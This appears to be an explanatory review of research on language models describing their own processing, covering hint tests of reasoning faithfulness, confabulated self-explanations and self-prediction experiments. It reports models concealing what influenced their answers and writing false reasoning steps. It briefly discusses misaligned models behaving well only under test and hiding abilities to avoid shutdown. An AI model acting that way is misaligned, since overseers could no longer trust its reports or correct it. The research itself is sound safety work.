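# Training language models to describe their own processing: error detection and confabulation

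## What it means for a model to describe its own processing

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, after training on a very large body of writing. Researchers have begun to train these models to describe their own processing, including what their internal numbers represent, which part of a prompt changed an answer, what habits they learned in earlier training, and how likely an answer is to be wrong. If these descriptions were accurate, people could ask a model why it did something and rely on the reply. At present they have to examine the model's internals or run it many times. Most of the evidence on accuracy dates from 2025 and 2026, and some of it conflicts. This evidence bears on whether a model that describes itself also gets better at catching its own errors, and on how often its descriptions are plausible but false.

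### From text to activations and back

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, so the list for "bank" can reflect the word "river" three words earlier. A second step then works on each position's list separately. The resulting list is called an activation, meaning the numbers a model computes at one layer for one piece of text. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token it could write next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The higher a setting called the temperature, the more often the model picks unlikely tokens. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely one.

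A model's activations can represent things that never appear in the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from their employer Anthropic, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model continued with "Austin". The sentence never mentions Texas, but the researchers found a pattern in the activations that represents it. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the model wrote "Sacramento".

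The layers compute with weights, a huge set of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For each example, the training program compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired output more likely. A developer can use less computation by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, while keeping the original weights frozen. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

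When a model writes an explanation after its answer, its attention steps can still use activations from the earlier words. So the model could, in principle, use its earlier processing while describing it, though ordinary training on text does not require this.

### Behaviour, causes and internal states

A self-description is any statement a model makes about its own behaviour, the causes of that behaviour or its internal states. These three kinds of claim need very different checks. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends an expensive pair of headphones.

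"I tend to recommend expensive products" is a claim about behaviour. Put a few hundred shopping questions to the assistant and count.

"I recommended these because you travel a lot" is a claim about a cause. Testing it requires rerunning the conversation without the remark about travel to see whether the recommendation changes, because counting recommendations can't establish the cause. A rerun with one thing changed is called a counterfactual.

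A model that says "My activations represented luxury while I processed your message" is making a claim about an internal state. Only someone with access to the activations can check it. They can swap patterns, as in the Texas case, or use concept injection, which means adding a concept's pattern to the activations and asking the model whether it detects the change.

A model that succeeds at one of these may fail at another. It could correctly report that it prefers expensive products and still give a false reason for its choice of headphones today. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models monitor and regulate their own work, treats reporting internal states, being aware of one's own behaviour, and predicting one's own success at a task as separate topics.

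### Faithful accounts and confabulated ones

A model's self-description is faithful if an independent measurement shows that it matches what the model does or computes. The measurement has to be independent because a second self-description from the model is no more reliable than the first. Confabulation is a fluent, plausible self-description that does not match what happened, given without intent to deceive.

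People confabulate too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of target answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

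Nisbett and Wilson argue that people come up with such reasons by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, and then report that as the cause. An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows supports this explanation. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. They rated the applicant and then stated how much each detail had influenced each rating. A second group never saw the file and guessed how such details would influence a person. The correlations between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.77 to 0.99.

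For judgments of the applicant's intelligence, where common sense is a good guide, the participants' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects. For judgments of how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. The accurate and inaccurate reports seem to have come from the same guesswork, so a correct report doesn't prove that the person giving it looked inward.

Nisbett and Wilson concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that a memorised word pair may have been only one of the causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptics about introspection have misread what the stocking case targets. These objections don't undermine the method, which also works for machines. Researchers find out what caused a choice, then compare the stated reason with that cause and with an outsider's guess.

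### Why fluency proves nothing

A language model is far better equipped for this guesswork than a shopper, because its training text contains many explanations of how people solved sums, chose products and wrote poems. It can produce the sort of explanation that usually follows a given answer without drawing on the computation that produced the answer.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The account listed six stages, from brainstorming to revision, and the last included the claim that the model had "read the poem aloud several times". A human poet might write that sentence, but the model had no voice and had done no drafting.

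Comșa and Shanahan propose that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Accuracy alone is not enough, since a model can correctly state how many layers it has because a web page in its training text gave the number.

In their example of a report that passes, they had Gemini Pro 1.0 write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own temperature was high or low. At the low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At the high setting, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the judgement through its effect on the sentence.

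Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare such a link to a patient reading a thermometer and announcing a fever. They repeated the temperature-reporting exercise on four GPT and Gemini models but asked for either a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the real setting, so changing the request was enough to break the link. Song and colleagues would therefore also require privileged access, meaning that a model can describe itself better than another model can with the same data and resources.

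Longer explanations have the same problem. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined questions on which the same model gave opposite answers under two conditions, and compared the step-by-step reasoning. After statements about the source of the answer were removed, texts that reached opposite answers were 96% as similar as texts that reached the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. Similarity scores are a crude measure, because one "not" can reverse an argument. Still, if an explanation would fit the opposite answer almost unchanged, a reader can learn little from it about why the model gave this one.

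### The hint test

The usual check on a model's stated reasons is the hint test. A sum that Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, uses as an illustration shows the steps:

1. The tester asks for 15 + 27, and the model answers 42.
2. The tester asks again, with a line in the prompt that presents 40 as the system's answer. The hint is wrong on purpose, so that the model is unlikely to arrive at it unaided.
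3. If the answer is still 42, the trial drops out. If it is now 40, the tester attributes the change to the hint, the only thing that differed.
4. A judge, usually another language model, examines the reasoning that came before the answer. Reasoning that acknowledges the planted line counts as faithful. Reasoning that runs "15 + 27 = 40", with no mention of the line, counts as unfaithful.

The score is a simple fraction:

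faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all changed answers

Real tests use harder multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* how the method developed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted biasing features in prompts, such as an answer credited to an expert. The models shifted their answers towards the suggestion but did not mention it in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. When hints changed the models' answers, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so length is not a sign of faithfulness.

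Those percentages became the standard evidence that models hide their reasons, but they are less reliable than they look. Young ran the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and collected 10,276 changed answers, of which the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7%. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a more lenient judge explain the difference.

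The judge matters a great deal. Young graded the same answers twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4 and once with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models:

| What the hint presents as the source of the answer | Acknowledged, per Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, per keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier reply | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
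| Tags in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When the hint was the professor's view, the reasoning counted as faithful nearly always under the keyword search and about half the time under Claude Sonnet 4's judgment. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which is closer to what a reader wants to know. A model that mentions the professor's view and then constructs an independent-looking argument for it can pass the keyword search but fail the other test.

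How often a model appears to mention a hint also depends on which text the reader sees. By a rough keyword count, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. Some companies now show only a summary of the reasoning. A LessWrong post, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on …*, covers newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but its judge graded only summaries of their reasoning. The results still suggest that reasoning is more faithful when the hint is wrong than when it is right, though a model given a correct hint may have reached the answer by sound reasoning anyway.

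Mehta's main figure is lower than Young's average, with 11 leading models mentioning hints in 20.7% of trials. But Mehta counted every trial that contained a hint, including those where the model ignored it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored a false tag and correctly expanded GDP as "Gross Domestic Product", yet the trial still counted as a failure to mention the hint. The figure is therefore a poor measure of whether models conceal their reasons, though it reasonably measures how often they mention odd things in a prompt.

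Asking models to be more open may also lead them to confabulate. Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, and scored 68.2% of the replies as reporting one. But the scoring looked for words such as "hint" and "metadata", so it would also have counted replies that there were no hints. Mehta did not check the scoring against human readers.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) criticize the hint test. They argue that any explanation in words compresses a vast computation, so an explanation that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They took cases that had failed the test and replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases, which shows that the reasoning had affected those answers even though it left out the hint.

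Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations per question and counted a success if at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, one small Google model got close to 90% with 16 attempts. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations would, on average, reach 89% over 16 independent tries, and a user normally reads one explanation. Their reply is that extra attempts barely helped with hints hidden in tags or visual marks, so the measure at least separates some kinds of omission from others.

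*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, without artificial hints planted in the prompt. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. The model hardly needs it for multiple-choice questions with the answer planted in the prompt.

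### Adding 36 and 59

When an explanation omits a hint, the steps it does include may or may not have taken place, and checking requires looking at the model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer as 4. The model wrote down 0.8 as the cosine. The researchers found no sign that it had calculated the cosine. They found that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When they suppressed the patterns for 4 and for division by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. Zaman and Srivastava's defence of incomplete explanations does not cover this case, because the written step was false.

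This result can also occur without a planted hint. Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. The model had used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other found only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the estimate with the last digit gave 95.

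The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is how schools teach addition. This description is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no carrying step. They also traced the longer conversation and found the same two paths.

The tracing relies on a simplified stand-in for the model, and the researchers estimate that it gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The arithmetic finding has better support than that figure suggests. In a text where the model was about to complete the year 1995, the researchers swapped the "6 plus 9" pattern for "9 plus 9", and the model produced 1998. Claude 3.5 Haiku also does not seem to be a special case. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark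 found that three other models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating the helix, somewhat like turning the hands of a clock, which is also not how schools teach addition.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to add because training rewarded correct sums, whatever internal method produced them. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text by people who did carry the 1, and training never compared the model's explanation with the method it used.

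## The proposal to train self-description, and the case against it

The obvious remedy is to build that comparison into training by finding out how a model reached an answer, then training it to give that account when asked. Belinda Li, a researcher at MIT, argues for this in *Introspective Interpretability* (2026). Specialists in interpretability, the study of how models work inside, currently use their own tools on models far smaller than the ones people use. Li wants users to be able to question the model itself. Li posted the essay in February 2026, though its header is misdated February 2024.

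### What counts as introspective

Li's example is a medical model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. Suppose the user had suggested acid reflux, but the clinical evidence points to a different diagnosis. Li would call the model introspective only if its account of the diagnosis meets the criteria of self-consistency, causality and privileged access.

Self-consistency is another term for faithfulness. If the model tends to adopt users' suggestions even when the evidence contradicts them, it should report something like "My diagnosis is being influenced by the user's suggested answer."

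Causality means that a change in the behaviour also changes the description, and vice versa. If developers train the model to stop adopting suggestions, it should stop reporting that it adopts them. Li would also like to train the model only to state that it ignores suggestions, and see it begin to ignore them. This is risky because the model might learn the statement without changing its behaviour, and the developers would then have trained a confabulation. Li concedes that causality may be impossible to enforce for every kind of change. Training could also break the mechanism that produces the descriptions, a point Li credits to the researcher Samuel Marks.

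Privileged access, which Song and colleagues also require, means that the medical model must describe itself better than a second model with equal resources can. Li also gives the second model access to the medical model's inputs and outputs. The medical model therefore gains no advantage by rerunning the case without the user's suggestion and reporting the difference, because the second model could run the same check.

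Li writes that introspective methods outperform outside explainers by definition. This is true but uninformative, because a model that failed to outperform them wouldn't count as introspective. Li acknowledges that whether any model qualifies, and on which questions, is an empirical matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

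Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, would require a model to have privileged access and also to represent its own states as states. They note that a model uses its activations when it labels a film review as negative, yet nobody calls that introspection. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could detect tampering reliably without monitoring itself in this sense. Li leaves the requirement out because it has no obvious practical benefit for interpretability. That seems right for a doctor who wants to know where a diagnosis came from, since a reliable report is useful whatever mechanism produces it.

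### How the training would work

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turn the idea into a training objective. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't penalise a mismatch between two answers. They propose scoring related outputs together. For the medical model, a set might contain the diagnosis with the user's suggestion, the diagnosis without it, and the model's description of what the suggestion did. The set scores 0 if the description fits the two diagnoses and −1 if it doesn't. Training then tries to maximise a sum:

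total score = usual training score + λ × average consistency score

The number λ sets how much consistency counts. A developer can use the score to correct either the description or the behaviour until the two match.

### The claimed benefits

A model that learns to describe itself should need fewer examples than an outside explainer, because it has direct access to its own computations, while another model must first learn to translate between the two models' internal numbers. This claim has some experimental support. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues used 0.8% of the training data to match a simple lookup method. Li also hopes that these skills will combine, so that a model could answer kinds of questions about itself that its training never covered.

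Non-experts could use the results, because a doctor could ask the medical model a follow-up question in the same chat instead of running a separate tool. Li compares this to ChatGPT, which brought years-old technology to a mass audience through a chat window. Li also argues that users would trust the chatbot less if a separate tool contradicted it. But that is a reason to want the tool, because the doctor ought to trust the chatbot less if it cites symptoms and an independent readout shows that it copied the user.

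Li also expects behaviour to become more predictable. The same part of a model often responds to unrelated concepts in different contexts, so an explanation that holds for one patient may fail for the next. Requiring the model's behaviour to fit a short description would push it towards methods that can be described briefly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds by two parallel paths but describes itself as carrying the 1. It would have to either start carrying the 1 or change its description.

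Users could then control the model through its descriptions. A user might tell the model to stop taking gender into account, and it would change its procedure. Users can already make such a request in a prompt, but Li thinks that tying the model's statements to its behaviour in training would make it comply more reliably. Li cites no experiment that shows this.

### Catching an error before the answer

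Li's most ambitious claim is that a model able to reason about its own mechanisms could monitor itself in real time. It could notice a likely hallucination, meaning a confident false statement, and correct it before the user sees it. It could do the same with an unsafe plan or a misleading correlation. Li writes that introspection "could enable" such monitoring but reports no test of it.

The forecast needs an extra step, because a true account of how a model reached an answer doesn't show whether the answer is right. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and correctly reports that it relied on a strong association between the city and the country. The report is faithful, but it gives no sign that the correct answer is Canberra.

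Pres and colleagues meet the same problem when they treat calibration as a kind of self-description. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. To train this, they would have the model state its probability of answering a question correctly, sample N answers to that question, and score the statement:

calibration score = how closely the stated probability agrees with (right answers ÷ N)

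If the model states a confidence of 0.7 and gets 7 of 10 samples right, it scores well. But the model can't tell by itself which samples are right, as Pres and colleagues point out, so the trainer needs an outside answer key. Checking a claim about whether a hint changed an answer takes only two runs of the model, one with the hint and one without. Learning to describe hints might still teach a model something that helps it spot its errors, such as the difference between recalling a fact and guessing, but that would need evidence.

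In a convincing test, researchers would train a model to describe its processing, give it unfamiliar questions, and record which of its draft answers it flags as doubtful. These flags would have to identify errors more accurately than flags from the same model after an equal amount of unrelated training, flags from a second model trained on the same descriptions, and the simple method of asking a question several times and distrusting answers that vary.

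False alarms matter too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 draft answers are wrong, and the model flags 60 of those along with 90 of the 900 correct ones. Then 90 of its 150 flags are false. If the model rewrites everything it flags, it could spoil more answers than it repairs. So the test should also compare the accuracy of final answers with and without monitoring.

### An earlier proposal with a different motive

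Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, had already proposed training models to report on themselves accurately. They wanted to learn whether an AI system has experiences, desires or pain, which might mean people owe it moral consideration. Self-reports are the main evidence of such states in humans, but a language model's statement that it is in pain is nearly worthless as evidence, because its training text is full of people saying they are in pain.

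Perez and Long propose to start by training a model on questions with checkable answers, such as whether it can take images as input, whether it knows more about one topic than another, whether it wrote a given passage, and whether it checks for wheels when deciding if a picture shows a car. The trainers would hold back whole categories of questions to test whether the skill carries over to them. They would ask the model whether it feels pain only after that. The proposal draws on work by Lin and colleagues, who in 2022 trained a model to state in words how likely it was to answer correctly.

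Much of the plan is meant to stop the model from answering without introspection. The trainers would remove text that describes the model or similar ones from the training data, and limit step-by-step reasoning so that the model couldn't study its own outputs before answering. They would also train a control model on matching questions that require no self-knowledge. For example, if the main model is asked for its own accuracy on a school maths test, the control is asked for the average accuracy. If the main model is more likely than the control to report pain, Perez and Long would count the difference as introspective evidence for pain.

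They recognize that the training might create the consciousness it is meant to detect, since on some theories a system becomes conscious by representing its own states. A "yes" from the trained model would then be weak evidence that the original was conscious. A "no" would still be informative if the training could not have removed consciousness.

Perez and Long say they aren't confident the plan would work. It depends on models generalizing from questions with known answers to questions whose answers nobody can check. Li's programme can avoid this problem for most of its uses, because a developer can check the model's answers, for instance by rerunning the medical case without the suggestion. Li also thinks strong forms of consciousness are unlikely to emerge in current models, even if those models meet the definition.

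### Stale labels and easy guesses

Training a model to describe itself can change the behaviour it is learning to describe. Suppose the medical model followed a suggestion when the trainers recorded its behaviour, but the training then makes it ignore suggestions. The label based on that record is now false, and further training on it teaches the model to misdescribe itself. Li lists the options: produce new labels continually or occasionally, or keep the old ones and hope the behaviour doesn't shift much. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by training one copy to describe another copy that stayed fixed, though they acknowledge that this isn't strictly self-description. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) later found that explanations could track a model's current behaviour despite fixed labels, provided that training also penalised changes in behaviour.

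It is harder to rule out that a model is guessing which words matter. In "Paris is the capital of", anyone can see that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the". A model could learn to name the important words in thousands of such sentences without consulting its own processing. Li proposes selecting examples where common sense doesn't reveal which words matter, but admits that finding them is not trivial.

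Singh and colleagues show how easily researchers can miss this. In an earlier experiment, Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" into two groups, according to the activations they produced in a model. Given some sorted examples, the model sorted new sentences well above chance, which looked like knowledge of its own activations. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that received only the numbers representing the input words, before any layer had processed them. The classifier did at least as well as the model. They also tested a variant that grouped sentences by whether they described a wrong. When they shuffled the labels so that the groups no longer matched the meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always naming the larger group.

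These models had no training in self-description, but a trained one could take the same shortcut. Li addresses this with the privileged access test, which compares the model with a second model trained on the same examples. Guessing from obvious patterns in the examples should help both models, so only the first model's lead over the second is evidence of privileged access.

### Costs to other abilities

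Training a model to describe its own processing may make it worse at everything else. Li considers this an open empirical question and suggests the standard precautions, such as continuing to train on ordinary language tasks and penalising large changes.

Pres and colleagues add that a model can score well on consistency and still be useless. A medical model that always advised seeing a specialist would never contradict itself and would be easy to describe. They would therefore combine the consistency score with training that rewards helpful, specific answers. They also cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users, so the method can worsen the fault in Li's medical example.

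Pres and colleagues argue that a model able to explain itself would be worth having "even at some cost to raw accuracy", because opaque predictions keep models out of high-stakes work. Whether they are right depends on how much accuracy is lost. A doctor might accept one extra wrong diagnosis in a thousand in exchange for explanations that expose many others, but would be unlikely to accept one in twenty.

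### Misplaced trust and deception

Better descriptions may lead people to rely on them too much. Li and colleagues warn that users could overestimate a model's trustworthiness and that developers could build oversight around its statements. They say that people in high-stakes settings must always check the statements with more rigorous techniques. This requirement removes much of the benefit for non-experts. The doctor is in a high-stakes setting and can't inspect activations. Developers would have to do the checking in advance, on a sample of cases, and the doctor would have to hope that the current case resembles those in the sample.

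Self-knowledge might also help a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers didn't intend. Li and colleagues write that a model that understands its training and can tell a test from real use could behave well only during the test. They don't answer this concern. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) adds that such a model could hide its abilities to avoid being shut down, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar worry about deception but calls it speculative. Perez and Long noted in 2023 that nobody had shown that introspection training increases such risks. They still advised against giving these models tools or training them on questions such as which dangerous behaviours the training fails to discourage.

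Pres and colleagues give the fullest reply. They accept that strong pressure for consistency could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which might help it anticipate oversight. But they expect models that describe themselves reliably to be easier to oversee, and suggest that a deceptive model "might simply report its deceptive intent". They also note that researchers have recorded at least one case of a model reporting its own misalignment.

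This depends on whether honesty about hints and diagnoses carries over to hidden motives, the one subject the model has a reason to lie about. Trainers can't write a correct label for a motive they haven't discovered. They could plant hidden motives in test models and train those models to confess them, but they would still be relying on the habit of confessing to extend to motives nobody planted.

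## Predicting one's own behaviour: the test for privileged access

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test of whether a model has privileged access to itself. The model and a second model are both trained on the same record of the first model's behaviour, and the test compares how well each predicts what the first model will do on new prompts.

### How the test works

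The researchers give the model, M1, thousands of short prompts, such as "What is the next country: France, Japan, Portugal", and record its answers. They turn each prompt into a hypothetical question: "If someone gave you this prompt, what would be the second letter of your answer?" They fine-tune M1 on these questions, with the letters from its recorded answers as the correct replies. They then fine-tune the outsider, M2, on the same questions and replies, which teaches it what M1 would do.

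The questions ask for a property of the answer rather than the whole answer, because M1 could give the whole answer by ignoring the "if" and responding to the prompt. Both models must also reply immediately, so M1 can't write out its answer and read off the letter.

An invented test with four new prompts shows the reasoning:

| New prompt | M1's actual answer | M1 predicts | M2 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
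| sheep, lion, cow | goat | o | i |
| eagle, hawk, owl | falcon | a | a |
| trout, salmon, cod | tuna | u | a |
| ant, bee, wasp | hornet | e | o |

M1 gets three right and M2 gets two. M2 may have learned from the record that "o" is M1's most common second letter, but always guessing "o" would also get two right. Both models had the same record, so M1's lead must come from something other than the record. Four prompts are too few to prove anything, and a real test needs the lead to hold over many more.

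Binder and colleagues suspect that M1 outperforms M2 by simulating itself. On this account, M1 works out internally that it would say "goat" and extracts the "o" before it writes anything. M2 can process the same prompt, but it arrives at its own answer, perhaps "pig". They did not look inside the models to check this hypothesis.

### What Binder and colleagues found

The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Each model was trained on about 30,000 examples from six sets of prompts, including lists of countries and colours, and then tested on six new sets, including lists of animals. The same properties were predicted in training and testing, including the first few letters and words of an answer, whether a number was odd or even, and whether the model had picked the more wealth-seeking of two options.

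Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with only 36.6% accuracy. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama with only 31.8%. Testing both directions matters because a lead in only one could simply mean that M1 was the better model. GPT-3.5 had a lead of only 0.8 points.

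More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Even if training made M1's answers more predictable, that would not be enough to explain the gap, because M2 was predicting the same answers.

The best evidence may be that the models learned to predict how likely their different answers were without being trained on those probabilities. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked for the second letter of its answer, it should say "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. The training data contained only M1's most likely answer to each prompt. On the second letters of animal names, training Llama on its own behaviour still cut its average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points. The model trained to predict Llama had an error of 21.3. But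 Llama had no clear advantage on some other kinds of question, such as those about wealth-seeking.

These results are good evidence that a model has an advantage in predicting its own behaviour, but not that its predictions are reliable. Llama passed the test even though more than half of its predictions about itself were wrong.

### Changing the behaviour

A model might also pass because it has memorised facts about itself. Binder and colleagues tested this by changing a model's behaviour after training it to predict itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked for a prediction, but they shifted GPT-4o's answers to other prompts too. In their illustration, a model that used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" now continues it with "China", so the correct prediction for the second letter of its answer changes from "o" to "h".

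On prompts where the answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new answer 35.4% of the time and its old one 21.7%. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. A model relying on memorised facts should have predicted the old answers more often, so self-simulation looks more plausible. But the predictions were still wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, and after training on more of Claude's answers, the models could no longer predict their own behaviour.

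### Where the lead disappears

The models failed to predict their own behaviour when the answer was long. They did no better than always guessing the most common reply when predicting whether a film review they wrote would be positive, what they would call the main character of a story, or how many words they would write. Self-simulation would explain this, because a model might be able to work out one word before writing anything, but could hardly work out a whole story.

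The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to pressure. Researchers asked Llama whether it would change its answer if the user replied "Are you sure?". After training, Llama was right 74.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same record, was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no privileged access in its own experiments on unexpected behaviour, but notes that Li and colleagues did find an advantage with hints.

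Llama mostly predicted correctly how it would respond to "Are you sure?", but it failed the test because GPT-4o predicted Llama's responses at least as well. Someone deciding how hard to press Llama could use either model's predictions. Perhaps models give in according to patterns that anyone can learn from a record of past responses, in which case introspection would add little. GPT-4o's greater ability may also have hidden a small advantage for Llama.

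Binder and colleagues mention the failure most relevant to error detection only in an appendix. In early experiments, most of the models predicted whether their own answer to a question would be correct no better than if they had always given the most common reply. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) later compared models from five families on this task and found no consistent advantage for a model judging itself. As in the Sydney example, simulating an answer in advance does not show whether it is right. Binder and colleagues hope that the simulated answer comes with a probability that the model can report as its confidence. This would help only to the extent that the model gives its wrong answers lower probabilities.

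The training also did not make the models more self-aware in general. On a broad test of models' knowledge of themselves and their situation, GPT-4o's overall score went from 47% to 48%, while a control model trained on similar tasks without self-prediction scored 49%. GPT-4o did improve from 26% to 41% on one task, but that task involved predicting its own output and so closely resembled the training.

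Binder and colleagues concede that their tasks have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know what a model would answer can run it. This is a problem under the stricter definitions of Li and Song and colleagues, who would let the outsider run the model. The outsider can give M1 the animal prompt and read the second letter off the answer. This takes little compute and is nearly always right, while M1's own prediction is right about half the time.

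### A stranger and a twin

M2 in these experiments was always a rather different model from M1. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model. M1 may predict itself better than M2 does only because M2 tends to answer differently, for example with "pigs" where M1 answers "goats". A model very similar to M1 would also answer "goats", and might predict M1 just as well. The most similar pair in Binder and colleagues' study was probably GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted it with about 36%, but two models from the same company may still differ internally.

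Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore included twins. They took 21 models with downloadable weights, some of which differed only in the random numbers that training started from, and gave them pairs of sentences where one was grammatical and the other was not. For each pair they measured two things:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2"), after asking which sentence is better

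P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, so the direct preference shows which sentence the model is more likely to write, while the stated preference shows which one it picks when asked. The researchers also swapped the order of the sentences and averaged the results, in case a model tended to answer "1" regardless of the sentences.

They then checked how well each model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences and those of every other model. If models could consult their own probabilities, each model's stated preferences should have matched its own direct preferences clearly better than a twin's. Instead, they matched a twin's about as well, and no correlation exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. After the researchers accounted for how similar the models were, each model's match with itself was slightly weaker than expected. They repeated the experiment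 with questions about which word best continues a text, including nonsense texts with no right answer, and again found that models had no special advantage in matching themselves.

The models were good at grammar by both measures, so they had understood the question. But the question was about English, and a model asked which sentence is better can answer from what it has read about grammar. It has no particular reason to report how likely it would be to write each sentence. The models also had no training in describing themselves, which Binder and colleagues found was necessary. The result is therefore a strong reason not to treat a model's opinions about language as a readout of its probabilities, but weaker evidence against privileged access in a model trained to describe itself.

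Song and colleagues' temperature study had the same outcome. Models that wrote a sentence and then judged their own temperature did no better than other models that saw only the request and the sentence, and neither group beat chance.

How much a twin's success matters depends on what the self-description is for. A developer who wants explanations can use the twin as the explainer and lose nothing. But Perez and Long want to know if a model is in pain, and a report that a twin could have made equally well is poor evidence that the model examined its own state.

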